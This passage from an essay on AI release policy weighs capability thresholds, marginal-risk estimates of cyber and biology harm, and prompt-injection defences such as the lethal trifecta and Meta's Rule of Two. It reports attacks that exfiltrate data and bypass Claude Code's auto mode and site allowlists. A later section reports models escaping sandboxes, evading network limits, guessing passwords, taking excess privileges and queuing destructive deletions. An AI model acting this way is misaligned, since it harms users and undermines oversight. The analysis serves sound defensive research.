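| 2 | 0.03 to 0.56 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.26 to 0.88 | Yes |

In practice, then, a single completion is enough to trigger safeguards, so the rule becomes stricter as testers add runs. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of triggering them in ten runs and a 63% chance in a hundred. Fixing the number of runs in advance stops a company from choosing it after seeing the results, but doesn't settle what that number should be.

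One fix would be to require the lower end of the interval to exceed a small positive rate, such as 1%, which would take two completions in ten runs. The proposal would then depend on the sort of disputable number its designers wanted to avoid. Another fix would be to drop the interval and say openly that any completion counts. That seems defensible, because one completion shows that the model can carry out the attack, provided the range worked properly, and a real attacker can try many times.

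Missing a dangerous model may be the more serious error. Ten failures are consistent with a true success rate as high as 31%, and a model that succeeds in one run in five would fail all ten about 11% of the time. A developer that wanted a margin of safety would need more runs or have to act on partial progress through the 32 steps.

The result of this test would not settle whether to release a model. In the paper, reaching the floor triggers scrutiny, and higher levels cover finding unknown flaws and breaking into well-defended targets. The danger that remains after release depends on who gets access and how well the safeguards work, and the paper's calculation of expected harm is meant to account for both. To check that calculation, auditors would need internal company data, such as how often banned users regain access.

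The approach works less well in biology. Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to set a number, partly because most tests measure what a model knows, while an attacker must also obtain materials and master laboratory skills. For AI research, they suggest measuring the normal rate of AI progress and checking whether a new model departs from it. They think this could fit all three companies' wording.

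### Vague thresholds, set by the companies they bind

Even companies that write the thresholds have trouble applying them. In its April 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.7, which Anterola and colleagues quote, Anthropic said it was "hard to be confident" whether a model passed its lower biology threshold. It said of the higher threshold that, on a literal reading, "many models already" gave significant help to people developing novel weapons. It nevertheless concluded that Opus 4.7 did not pass, because the literal reading did not match the risk it was concerned about, and said it would probably revise the wording. Anthropic may be right about the risk, but a threshold does not bind a company very tightly if the company can set aside its literal meaning after testing a model.

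Newman, Raman and their co-authors object to AI companies judging their own models. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (2025) describes the case of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had passed an early warning level for cyber attack. Google alone had decided where the threshold lay, whether the model had crossed it and what to do next. Food and drug makers do not have that freedom, and Newman and colleagues want governments, universities and civil society to help set and check the thresholds for AI.

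Companies also choose which dangers to measure. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, though persuasion is on Karnofsky's list and Google DeepMind has a category for harmful manipulation. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and said it would address the risk through other policies. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing, since the earlier version included a threshold for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists autonomous replication and long-range autonomy as areas for research, without the commitments attached to the High and Critical levels.

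Karnofsky responds to the charge of vagueness by arguing that companies could have waited years for properly researched thresholds while their models kept improving. In 2024 he argued that loose wording did little harm at the time because models failed even easy tests, so they fell short of the threshold on almost any reading. He predicted that this would change as models improved, and by 2026 it had, at least for cyber attack. That strengthens his case for limit evals but weakens the case for leaving the wording loose.

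Vague thresholds have sometimes led to earlier action. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High for biology without "definitive evidence" that it was, and Anthropic provisionally declared its lower biology threshold crossed for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. OpenAI also accepted long delays in its work on Astra under a threshold it wrote itself, although the Hugging Face incident had given it another strong reason to slow down. These cases are evidence against the claim that such commitments are empty, but they don't show what a company would do if it were losing to a rival and the tests were ambiguous.

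Outside audits would address part of the problem. iXBT's *OpenAI предложила правила внешнего аудита безопасности своих моделей* (2026) describes OpenAI's plan, published in September, to let independent organisations examine its safety cases, safeguards, tests for dangerous capabilities and serious incidents. OpenAI said it was already discussing trials with several organisations. The auditors and the company would agree the scope in advance, and access would take account of OpenAI's intellectual property. Auditors could find that OpenAI had tested a model badly or misread the results, but OpenAI would still decide which capabilities counted and set the thresholds.

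## The view that only added harm counts

Google DeepMind's threshold for cyber attack already depends on the extra harm a model would do. Some researchers judge every release by this *marginal risk*, the harm it adds to what people could already do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines the marginal risk of open-weight models as the increase in risk from intentional misuse beyond the risk from closed models or from older technology such as web search. A model's answer about a virus adds little risk if the same information is already on Wikipedia, even when the answer looks alarming in a test.

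The same reasoning applies to permissions. A chatbot with a search tool gives a criminal little that his browser does not, but a chatbot that can send thousands of personalised e-mails may save him months of work.

The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) described broad agreement that open releases should be judged by their marginal risk.

### Six steps and two examples

Kapoor and colleagues adapted six steps of assessment from computer security and tried them on two forms of misuse:

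| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of acquaintances or public figures |
| 2. Assess the existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools, such as fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until it fails | People already use Photoshop and face-swapping tools; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
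| 3. Assess existing defences | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws, and the same automated tools | Websites can take images down, but the software runs on ordinary devices |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open models | Non-experts can now make images of a chosen person, and real people have suffered |
| 5. Ask how easily new defences could reduce it | Fairly easily, since models also help defenders | With difficulty, since many of the models run on a phone |
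| 6. State uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools, and stronger models don't greatly favour attackers | People will go on misusing models already released, whatever safeguards later ones have |

They judged the added risk to be low for finding flaws and considerable for the images, so holding this view doesn't mean supporting every release. The low rating dates from February 2024 and depends on the assumptions in the last row. Two years later, models could take over a simulated corporate network by themselves, so applying that rating to current models would be unwise.

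Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that none of these six could show by itself that open models had added to the risk, but not that the studies were wrong. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with existing tools. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much risk open weights add beyond that of closed models.

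Comparing a model with those already available can support its release even when its capabilities are worrying. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b on practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons before publishing its weights in August 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and that open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. Anyone who wanted such a model could therefore already download one, which favours release on the added-harm view. But the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for a human expert, and a developer with a capability threshold might hold back a model for that reason alone.

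### Limits on risk

The six steps help to estimate added harm, but they don't settle how much is too much. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes setting a limit in advance on the likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries already have such limits. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. For AI, the limit might be that a model must not add more than a given number of percentage points to the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage.

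Koessler and colleagues consider these limits more principled than capability thresholds because they refer directly to the harm people want to avoid. A company that chooses its limit in advance is also less able to persuade itself that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. But estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, and companies that must stay under a limit have a reason to produce low ones. Setting a limit also requires deciding how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safety measures should count, and what to do when all of these are uncertain.

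For these reasons they would not let an estimate of risk decide a release by itself. They recommend using it to set capability thresholds:

1. Choose a limit on risk. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimate claim to do this, though companies can start experimenting now.
2. Trace how a capability could lead to harm, and estimate the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit.
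3. Make that level the capability threshold, and work out which safeguards would bring the risk back under the limit.
4. Test models against the threshold, and rely mainly on those results when deciding whether to go ahead.

The two views are compatible in this form. Added harm explains why a threshold belongs at a certain level, and developers still measure capability, which is easier than measuring added harm.

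### From attack counts to dollars

Anterola and colleagues, whose proposal for a common cyber threshold also includes an estimate of harm, show what the second step involves. They calculate the expected harm from each kind of attack as

N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the average damage from a success. Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, give a small example. If 10 ransomware gangs each make 200 attacks a year, 6.4% of attacks succeed and each success does $0.8 million of damage, the expected harm is about $102 million a year. They checked the figures by working out what the criminals would earn. Each gang would collect about $2.1 million in ransom, or $210,000 for each of its ten members before costs, which seemed plausible.

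To find the harm that AI adds, Anterola and colleagues subtract the harm that would have happened anyway:

added harm = (N₁ × P₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

The first bracket describes the world with the model, and the second describes a world without AI. The formula is applied to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, offered to everyone through a public API.

*Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates the baseline of existing cyber harm at $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate combines surveys of British businesses and American individuals with figures for worldwide spending on security. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion, but many victims never report.

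Anterola and colleagues divide the damage among ten kinds of attack, from phishing to attacks on an entire country's systems. For ransomware attacks on large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year, a 50% success rate and $4 million of damage per successful attack, which gives $100 billion a year.

They then assume that the model leads to 10% more of these attempts and that the extra 5,000 succeed 60% of the time, because Mythos Preview completed the cyber range in 6 of 10 runs. The extra attempts add $12 billion of harm, raising total harm for this kind of attack from $100 billion to $112 billion.

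**Sum the results.** Over all ten kinds of attack, the added harm is about $67.9 billion a year.

A multiplier **adjusts for the release condition**. It represents how exposed the world is compared with release through a public API. It combines the share of attackers who can get access, how much of the capability they get, how fast they can use it and how often they escape detection, and it includes an allowance for leaks.

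| Release condition | Multiplier | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public API | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public API with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Trusted access | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

The multiplier for trusted access is lowest for unskilled criminals, who would rarely pass an identity check, and highest for states, which can pose as legitimate customers.

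Anterola and colleagues compare the result with a limit of $1 billion, the amount of damage in California's definition of catastrophic risk. That limit is about 1.5% of $67.9 billion, so safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under a public API.

### How much the result depends on guesses

Anterola and colleagues present these numbers as illustrations. They chose the multipliers without measurements and adjusted the figures for the ten kinds of attack to add up to $500 billion. Trusted access comes out below $1 billion because they assumed it keeps out nearly all attackers. It would fail if real exposure were a little over three times as high as they assumed. The target of 1.5% also depends on the baseline, and would be about 7.4% with a baseline of $100 billion and 0.7% with one of $1 trillion.

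The main figure does not account for defenders' own use of AI. About 73% of the figure comes from phishing, e-mail fraud, common malware and ransomware attacks on small businesses, where Anterola and colleagues think AI defences are most mature. If defenders stopped all the extra harm from these attacks, $18.25 billion would remain.

They call $67.9 billion an upper bound for this reason, but they also lower the estimate by applying the higher success rates only to the extra attempts, although existing criminals could use the same model. If the 60% success rate applied to all 55,000 ransomware attempts on large companies, the added harm from those attacks would be $32 billion rather than $12 billion. Making the same change for the six most common kinds of attack would raise the overall total to about $164 billion.

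Success on a cyber range may also be a poor predictor of success against a real company. Anterola and colleagues made a second estimate by multiplying the chances of getting through each stage of an attack, and got 8.4% instead of 60%. They did not resolve the discrepancy and kept the higher figure.

Comparing a yearly total with the legal limit is also a problem, because California's law refers to damage from a single incident. Most of the $67.9 billion comes from small crimes, such as successful phishing attacks, which cost an average of $10,000 each in the calculation. Only two of the ten kinds of attack do more than $1 billion of damage on average, and by the paper's figures, public access would add one such successful attack about every 380 years. It would add a successful attack through a supplier's software about every three years. Those attacks average $500 million in damage, and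 some might exceed the limit. A single total hides these differences, which is a good reason to state likelihood and severity separately, as Koessler and colleagues do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also warns against settling too early on simplified risk scores.

The paper's sensitivity checks support one conclusion, that offering a model like Mythos Preview through a public API would add more than $1 billion of expected harm a year. This holds across the whole range for the baseline, and also if defenders cancel all the added harm from the low-skill attacks. But the total falls to about $0.55 billion when every assumption that lowers the estimate is combined, with a $100 billion baseline, complete defence against the low-skill attacks and the 8.4% success rate.

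Even if the conclusion is right, it doesn't help much in choosing between models. By the same method, a model that never completed the cyber range would add about $49.9 billion, so public access to the weaker models of 2025 would have exceeded the limit too. Either companies had been taking unacceptable risks for some time, or $1 billion a year is too strict a limit for a technology that hundreds of millions of people use. The calculation can't be used to tell which is true, because it leaves out the benefits.

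### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Cyber attacks leave records that researchers can use to estimate a baseline. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that researchers have to measure added capability by experiment. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for a biological attack, though neither study covered laboratory work.

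Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the laboratory work by giving 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen conversations for dangerous requests.

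The core task was to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a virus. These steps represented the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the participants used a virus not known to cause disease. They received safety training but no protocols, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

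Four people with language models (5.2%) and five with only the internet (6.6%) completed all three parts. A difference that small could easily arise by chance. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with them and 55.3% without, though this difference was not quite statistically significant. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

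So few people finished that Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all the tasks, an analysis they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that a novice with a model was 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with a model making success about a quarter less likely, or more than two and a half times as likely.

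The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but the actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

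Still, the result supports the main claim of the added-harm view, that a high test score does not show how much a model helps a particular person. These models outscored experts on some biology tests, yet they often gave participants the wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A novice may not recognise a bad answer or know what to ask next, whereas a trained biologist often would.

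The findings are also becoming outdated. Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, scored about 35% on a test of practical virology, according to Anterola and colleagues, while GPT-5.5 scored about 52% in April 2026. Human experts score about 22%. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case, since later models are stronger and people are learning to use them better.

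### The rising baseline

Suppose a regulator allows any release that adds less than $1 billion a year to the expected harm from what is already available. Ten companies release models one after another, each adding $900 million. Every release passes, but together they add $9 billion a year. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 calls this the "boiling frog" problem and argues for comparing marginal risk with a fixed standard, so that a series of small increases in risk does not end in an unacceptable release.

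Competition makes the problem worse. Anterola and colleagues note that OpenAI takes the behaviour of other developers into account when it assesses marginal risk. If every company does so, one careless release makes the next look safer by comparison. The figures in their calculation show how far the choice of baseline can change the answer for a single model:

| Mythos Preview under a public API, compared with | Added harm per year |
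|---|---|
| A world without AI | $67.9 billion |
| A public model that never completes the cyber range | $18.0 billion |
| A public model as capable as GPT-5.5 | $12.0 billion |

A comparison made on the day of release can also go out of date. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model. Its stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical if someone gets past its safeguards, and users can weaken those safeguards further by retraining it. The framework calls for predefined triggers that would require a new comparison.

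Kapoor and colleagues can partly answer this objection, because their framework allows baselines other than the latest rival, including hypothetical ones. A company could use a baseline from a fixed date, as OpenAI does when it compares a model's help with biological weapons to the help available from tools in 2021. They also expect defences to improve in response to new models, in which case ten small additions need not add up to the full $9 billion. They say theirs is "not a complete framework for making release decisions", because it does not weigh the benefits of a release or the downsides of withholding it, and cannot cover dangers that nobody has yet imagined.

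Comparing every release with a fixed baseline captures risk that builds up through many small additions. Better defences can't be relied on to offset that risk, since defenders may fall behind. But a fixed baseline can also lead a company to withhold a model when doing so achieves very little. If ten equally capable models are already free to download, withholding an eleventh prevents hardly any harm, even though all eleven look dangerous next to the tools of 2021. A company acting alone controls only what its own release adds, so marginal risk is a reasonable measure of its decision's effect. A government that can bind every company can also cap the total risk, but it then has to decide which companies may release models under the cap. If it simply goes in order of release, a late developer could be refused because an earlier one, whose model was no safer, had already used up the limit.

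## The view that the combination of permissions is what matters

A company deciding whether to connect a model to its e-mail has to consider what could go wrong with its particular model, passwords and data, as well as how much harm the model adds to the world. Many security engineers therefore assess the whole deployed system, and think that no single permission makes it dangerous. An agent that reads strangers' web pages can do little damage if it has no secrets to leak and nothing valuable to break. If the agent does handle secrets, it is still fairly safe from outsiders as long as none of them can influence it.

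Sienicki and Sienicki reason similarly about catastrophic risk. For harm by an autonomous system, they consider how capability combines with autonomy, access and other properties, and they reject the simple rule that more capable AI means greater danger. They don't treat all of these properties as necessary in every case, since people can do severe harm with systems that have little autonomy.

### Prompt injection

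The engineers' main worry is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something a model will read. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term, explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that the software around a model joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and any web page or e-mail the model has fetched into one long sequence of tokens. The model follows instructions in that sequence and can't reliably distinguish them by source. Developers can't simply train it to stop following written instructions, because its usefulness depends on following them.

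Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, in which a database runs text from a web form as if it were a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by telling the database which text is data. They can also label a web page as untrusted before a language model reads it, but the model may still follow instructions on the page.

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user tries to persuade a model to break its own rules. The victim of a prompt injection is usually the person the agent works for, so vetting customers does not prevent the attack. Repeating the attack also takes little effort. Anthropic warns in the system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report it published with the model in July 2026, that one text planted on a public page can compromise any agent that processes it.

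### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can follow a stranger's instructions to collect the user's private data and send it to the stranger. Willison listed 17 products and features in which this kind of theft had worked, beginning with ChatGPT in April 2023. The makers fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the way data was sent out.

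The route for sending data out is easy to overlook, because any tool that can request a web page or load an image can send data by including it in the address it requests. A single tool may also provide all three conditions. Willison gives the example of a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The connector could read public comments, open private projects and publish changes. Users now combine such tools themselves through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software, and the model's maker may never see the combination.

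Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate externally.

Meta's version covers sabotage as well as theft, because property C includes actions such as deleting a file or making a payment. An agent that needs all three properties must work under supervision, normally with a person approving its actions. An agent can also change configuration partway through a task. It might search the web first, then lose its outside connection before it opens internal systems. Planted instructions could still be in its memory, so the switch is only safe if the agent also loses the power to alter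 those systems.

### An e-mail assistant with one permission removed

Meta's worked example is an assistant that reads incoming mail, searches the user's inbox and sends replies. With all three permissions, a spam message could instruct it to gather private e-mails and forward them to the attacker. Taking away one permission at a time gives the following results:

| Arrangement | Harm that remains | Usefulness lost |
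|---|---|---|
| All three permissions | Theft of private mail; phishing messages sent to the user's friends | None |
| Reads mail only from trusted senders | Attacks from a trusted sender's hijacked account; the assistant's own mistakes | Help with mail from strangers, including new customers |
| Has no access to private mail or contacts | Spam sent from the assistant's account; misleading answers | Nearly everything, since it can't consult earlier correspondence |
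| Sends nothing new without approval, except to trusted recipients | False summaries; bad messages that the user approves without reading | Unattended replies to most people |

For e-mail, the third arrangement hardly exists outside a test environment. An incoming message can be both private and untrusted, as when a stranger writes about a medical matter. The practical choice is between filtering what comes in and controlling what goes out. Willison generally prefers the second because it reduces usefulness the least.

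Even then, designers have to find every way data can get out. In May 2026 he described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an office assistant that could send messages without approval, but only to the user's own inbox. The messages could contain images stored on outside websites. When the user opened a message, the request for the image could carry private data to an attacker.

### How often attacks succeed

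Security researchers measure prompt injection by attacking agents repeatedly, so a success rate means little without the number of attempts. In spring 2025, nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attacks in a contest organised by Gray Swan, a security company. The Decoder reported that more than 62,000 attacks succeeded, about 3.4%, and that every system failed at least once. In a later contest, 464 people made over 272,000 attacks on 13 models. Dziemian (2026) reported in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that at least one attack succeeded against every model.

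A low success rate per attempt gives limited protection against an attacker who can try repeatedly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives late-2025 results from a Gray Swan benchmark, in which a single strong attack on that model worked 4.7% of the time. At least one attack worked 33.6% of the time in ten attempts and 63% of the time in a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one in a hundred attempts would work about 99% of the time. The lower figure suggests that the model resists nearly every attack in some scenarios but fails after a few attempts in others.

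Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 shows a large improvement over Opus 4.8, which the company released two months earlier. These are the numbers of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded, with both models using extended reasoning:

| Task | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8, no added safeguards | Opus 5, no added safeguards | Opus 5, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 23 of 40 | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
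| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 7 of 14 | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Web browsing | 10 | 81 of 129 | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

Counting single attempts makes the same results look much smaller. Only 0.56% of the coding attacks on the unprotected Opus 5 succeeded, but that is about 45 successes in 8,000 attempts, spread over 13 scenarios.

The safeguards are separate programs that inspect what the model reads and, in the browser test, also block dangerous actions. They make a large difference for some models. Attacks on Claude Mythos 5, for example, succeeded in 71 of the 129 browser scenarios without the safeguards and in none with them.

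Comparison with 2025 is harder because the tests changed. For web browsing, Anthropic reported in late 2025 that an attacker with 100 attempts per environment had an 8.0% success rate against Opus 4.5, or 1.4% with improved safeguards. The later Opus 4.8 did much worse on the 2026 browser test, at 31.5% without safeguards, so that test was probably harder. For screen-based tasks, VentureBeat reported that attackers succeeded against Opus 4.6 in 78.6% of cases within 200 attempts in February 2026, and in 57.1% with safeguards. Those percentages equal 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios. If the scenarios were the same 14, the fall to one scenario for Opus 5 is a real and rapid improvement.

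Progress has been uneven across companies. Anthropic also tested rival models on attacks that Gray Swan had collected. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% against Luna, a weaker model in the same family as Sol. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a comparison that Gray Swan published later, in which Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best at 2.3% within 15 attacks and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst at 94.3%. Open-weight models were generally more vulnerable, and a company that runs one itself must also supply the safeguards around it.

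### A perfect score and the attack that followed

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in auto mode, where a separate classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester commissioned by Anthropic, tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. The same attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol in the comparable mode of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

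The ten tries at each scenario are not independent tests, so the sample is better treated as 72 scenarios. On that basis, the usual 95% interval for the share of scenarios that an attacker could break runs from zero to about 5%. A greater weakness is that the testers developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to auto mode. Anthropic warns in the system card that a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

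Less than three weeks after Anthropic published the result, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated an attack designed for auto mode. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, relayed his claim that it worked 80% of the time. Crosley points out in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the samples were tiny. The main version succeeded in three of five runs, and two configurations of a variant succeeded in three and four of five. Three in five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 15% to 95%, though even 15% would be enough for a criminal willing to keep trying.

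The two results are compatible. In the commissioned test, auto mode stopped a broad collection of existing attacks, so it probably makes ordinary users much safer. Rehberger showed that an expert who studies the defence can get past it. This supports Willison's preference for removing a permission over trying to detect every attack. He argues that catching 99% of attacks is "a failing grade" when an adversary can search for the remaining 1%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

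### Default settings for network access

Developers have not settled on one default. Some limit where an agent can connect, while others leave the connection open and check each action.

A list of approved websites protects data only if an attacker can't collect the data from any site on the list. Google's coding program Antigravity and Anthropic's office agent Claude Cowork both started with such lists, and Cowork's was meant to stop a hijacked agent from sending files to an attacker. Researchers at the security company PromptArmor got around both. Antigravity's list included a site where anyone can record incoming requests, and Cowork's included Anthropic's own service, where an attacker can also have an account.

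Claude's ordinary chat service uses a narrower rule. Its page-reading tool can open only addresses that the user typed or that its search tool returned, so planted text can't make it open a newly built address containing private data. An exception for links on pages it had already opened let the researcher Ayush Paul extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since removed the exception.

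OpenAI offers ChatGPT's strictest setting, Lockdown Mode, as an option. The mode, which began rolling out widely in June 2026, limits outgoing requests but does not stop planted instructions from reaching the model. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, said it was for people at elevated risk and "not meant for everyone", because it makes the product less useful. Willison infers that ChatGPT's normal settings do not robustly protect against a determined data thief.

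Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code on some plans from 14 August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other apps. It made the change because people had stopped reading the permission requests. In auto mode, a classifier blocks actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission.

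OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, can run its tools in isolated containers, but the security company Sophos notes that users have to turn this on.

### What users actually allow

Anthropic's figures on Claude Code are among the few measurements of the permissions people grant. Users approved 97% of requests to carry out an action but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they were willing to object when they had something substantial to read. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all permission checks.

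As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had also written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Anthropic counted 5% who allowed every command and another 43% who allowed a general programming tool such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. The share with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

These figures do not show how many sessions met all three of Willison's conditions. But a programmer's computer often contains private code and passwords, and coding agents routinely read software written by strangers. With an open network connection as well, a session that skips checks would meet all three conditions without supervision.

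Meta's rule relies on human approval when an agent needs all three properties, but people may not catch dangerous actions. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company and, partway through a coding session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic had an interest in the outcome. Still, the decline suggests that approval works better when it is required for a few important actions than for every step.

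### When the model exceeds its task

The combination view is more practical than capability thresholds and estimates of added harm because a company can list an agent's inputs, data and outgoing connections without predicting what a future attacker will do. But it assumes that software enforces the permissions as written and that the danger starts with an outsider.

Models sometimes get around their permissions. Antigravity's file tools blocked access to a file containing passwords, so Google's model, following planted instructions, read it through the command line. Models also exceed their limits without an attacker. While monitoring its internal use of Opus 5, Anthropic caught the model trying to get around network restrictions, and an early version guessed passwords after being accidentally logged out of a service.

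Anthropic has tested this behaviour in a deliberately weakened sandbox, using more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used files or credentials outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than earlier models to express suspicion that it was being tested.

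An agent can satisfy Meta's rule and still be dangerous in this way. One of Meta's examples is an internal coding agent that can change live systems but reads only trusted material, so it has properties B and C but not A. Anthropic describes a Claude session that tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips. Auto mode stopped the session. Anthropic does not attribute the attempt to planted instructions, and filtering out strangers' text would not have prevented a mistake by the model itself.

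Meta acknowledges this limit and presents the rule as a supplement to *least privilege*, the older principle that a program should have only the access its task requires. In another Anthropic case, Claude had to set up read-only billing access but chose a role with full administrative control. Willison recommends that any passwords a coding agent can see belong to test accounts with strict spending limits, to reduce the damage a thief or a faulty agent could do.

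## Releasing in steps, and whom a restriction delays

If a coding agent starts with a test account and a small spending limit, its first mistakes are likely to do little damage. Supporters of gradual release want developers to apply the same caution to whole models, starting with a few users or a weak model and widening access as they learn what goes wrong. On this view, a release is unsafe when it goes further than anyone has had time to check, especially if the developer can't reverse it.

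### The case for gradual release

OpenAI made releasing in steps well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that it thought people might use to write misleading news, impersonate others and produce spam. In February it announced the model but published only the smallest of four versions. Two larger ones followed in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) puts the time from announcement to full release at 264 days. OpenAI argued that each stage gave outsiders time to study one version before the next came out, and by November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

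That could mean the delay worked, or that the model was never very dangerous. Either way, the last stage of the delay protected less than it seemed to. In August, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own version of the largest model, built with about $50,000 of computing, roughly eleven weeks before OpenAI released the original.

In 2020, OpenAI offered GPT-3 through a hosted interface and kept the weights to itself. It said that selling access would help pay for research, and that small firms could not afford to run such a large model themselves. It also said that it could not foresee every use, so it preferred to start with a service it could adjust and broaden access over time, rather than publish the weights and have no way to respond to harm. Because the commercial and safety reasons both favored the same decision, we can't tell from the decision how much the safety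 reason mattered.

In 2022 the researcher Toby Shevlane described the general form of this arrangement, *structured access*. As Toh and Jain summarise it, the developer provides a capability through a controlled interface, so that it can enforce rules, monitor use and revoke access. The developer can therefore reverse a step in a release, which OpenAI could not do with GPT-2 because each version stayed public once published.

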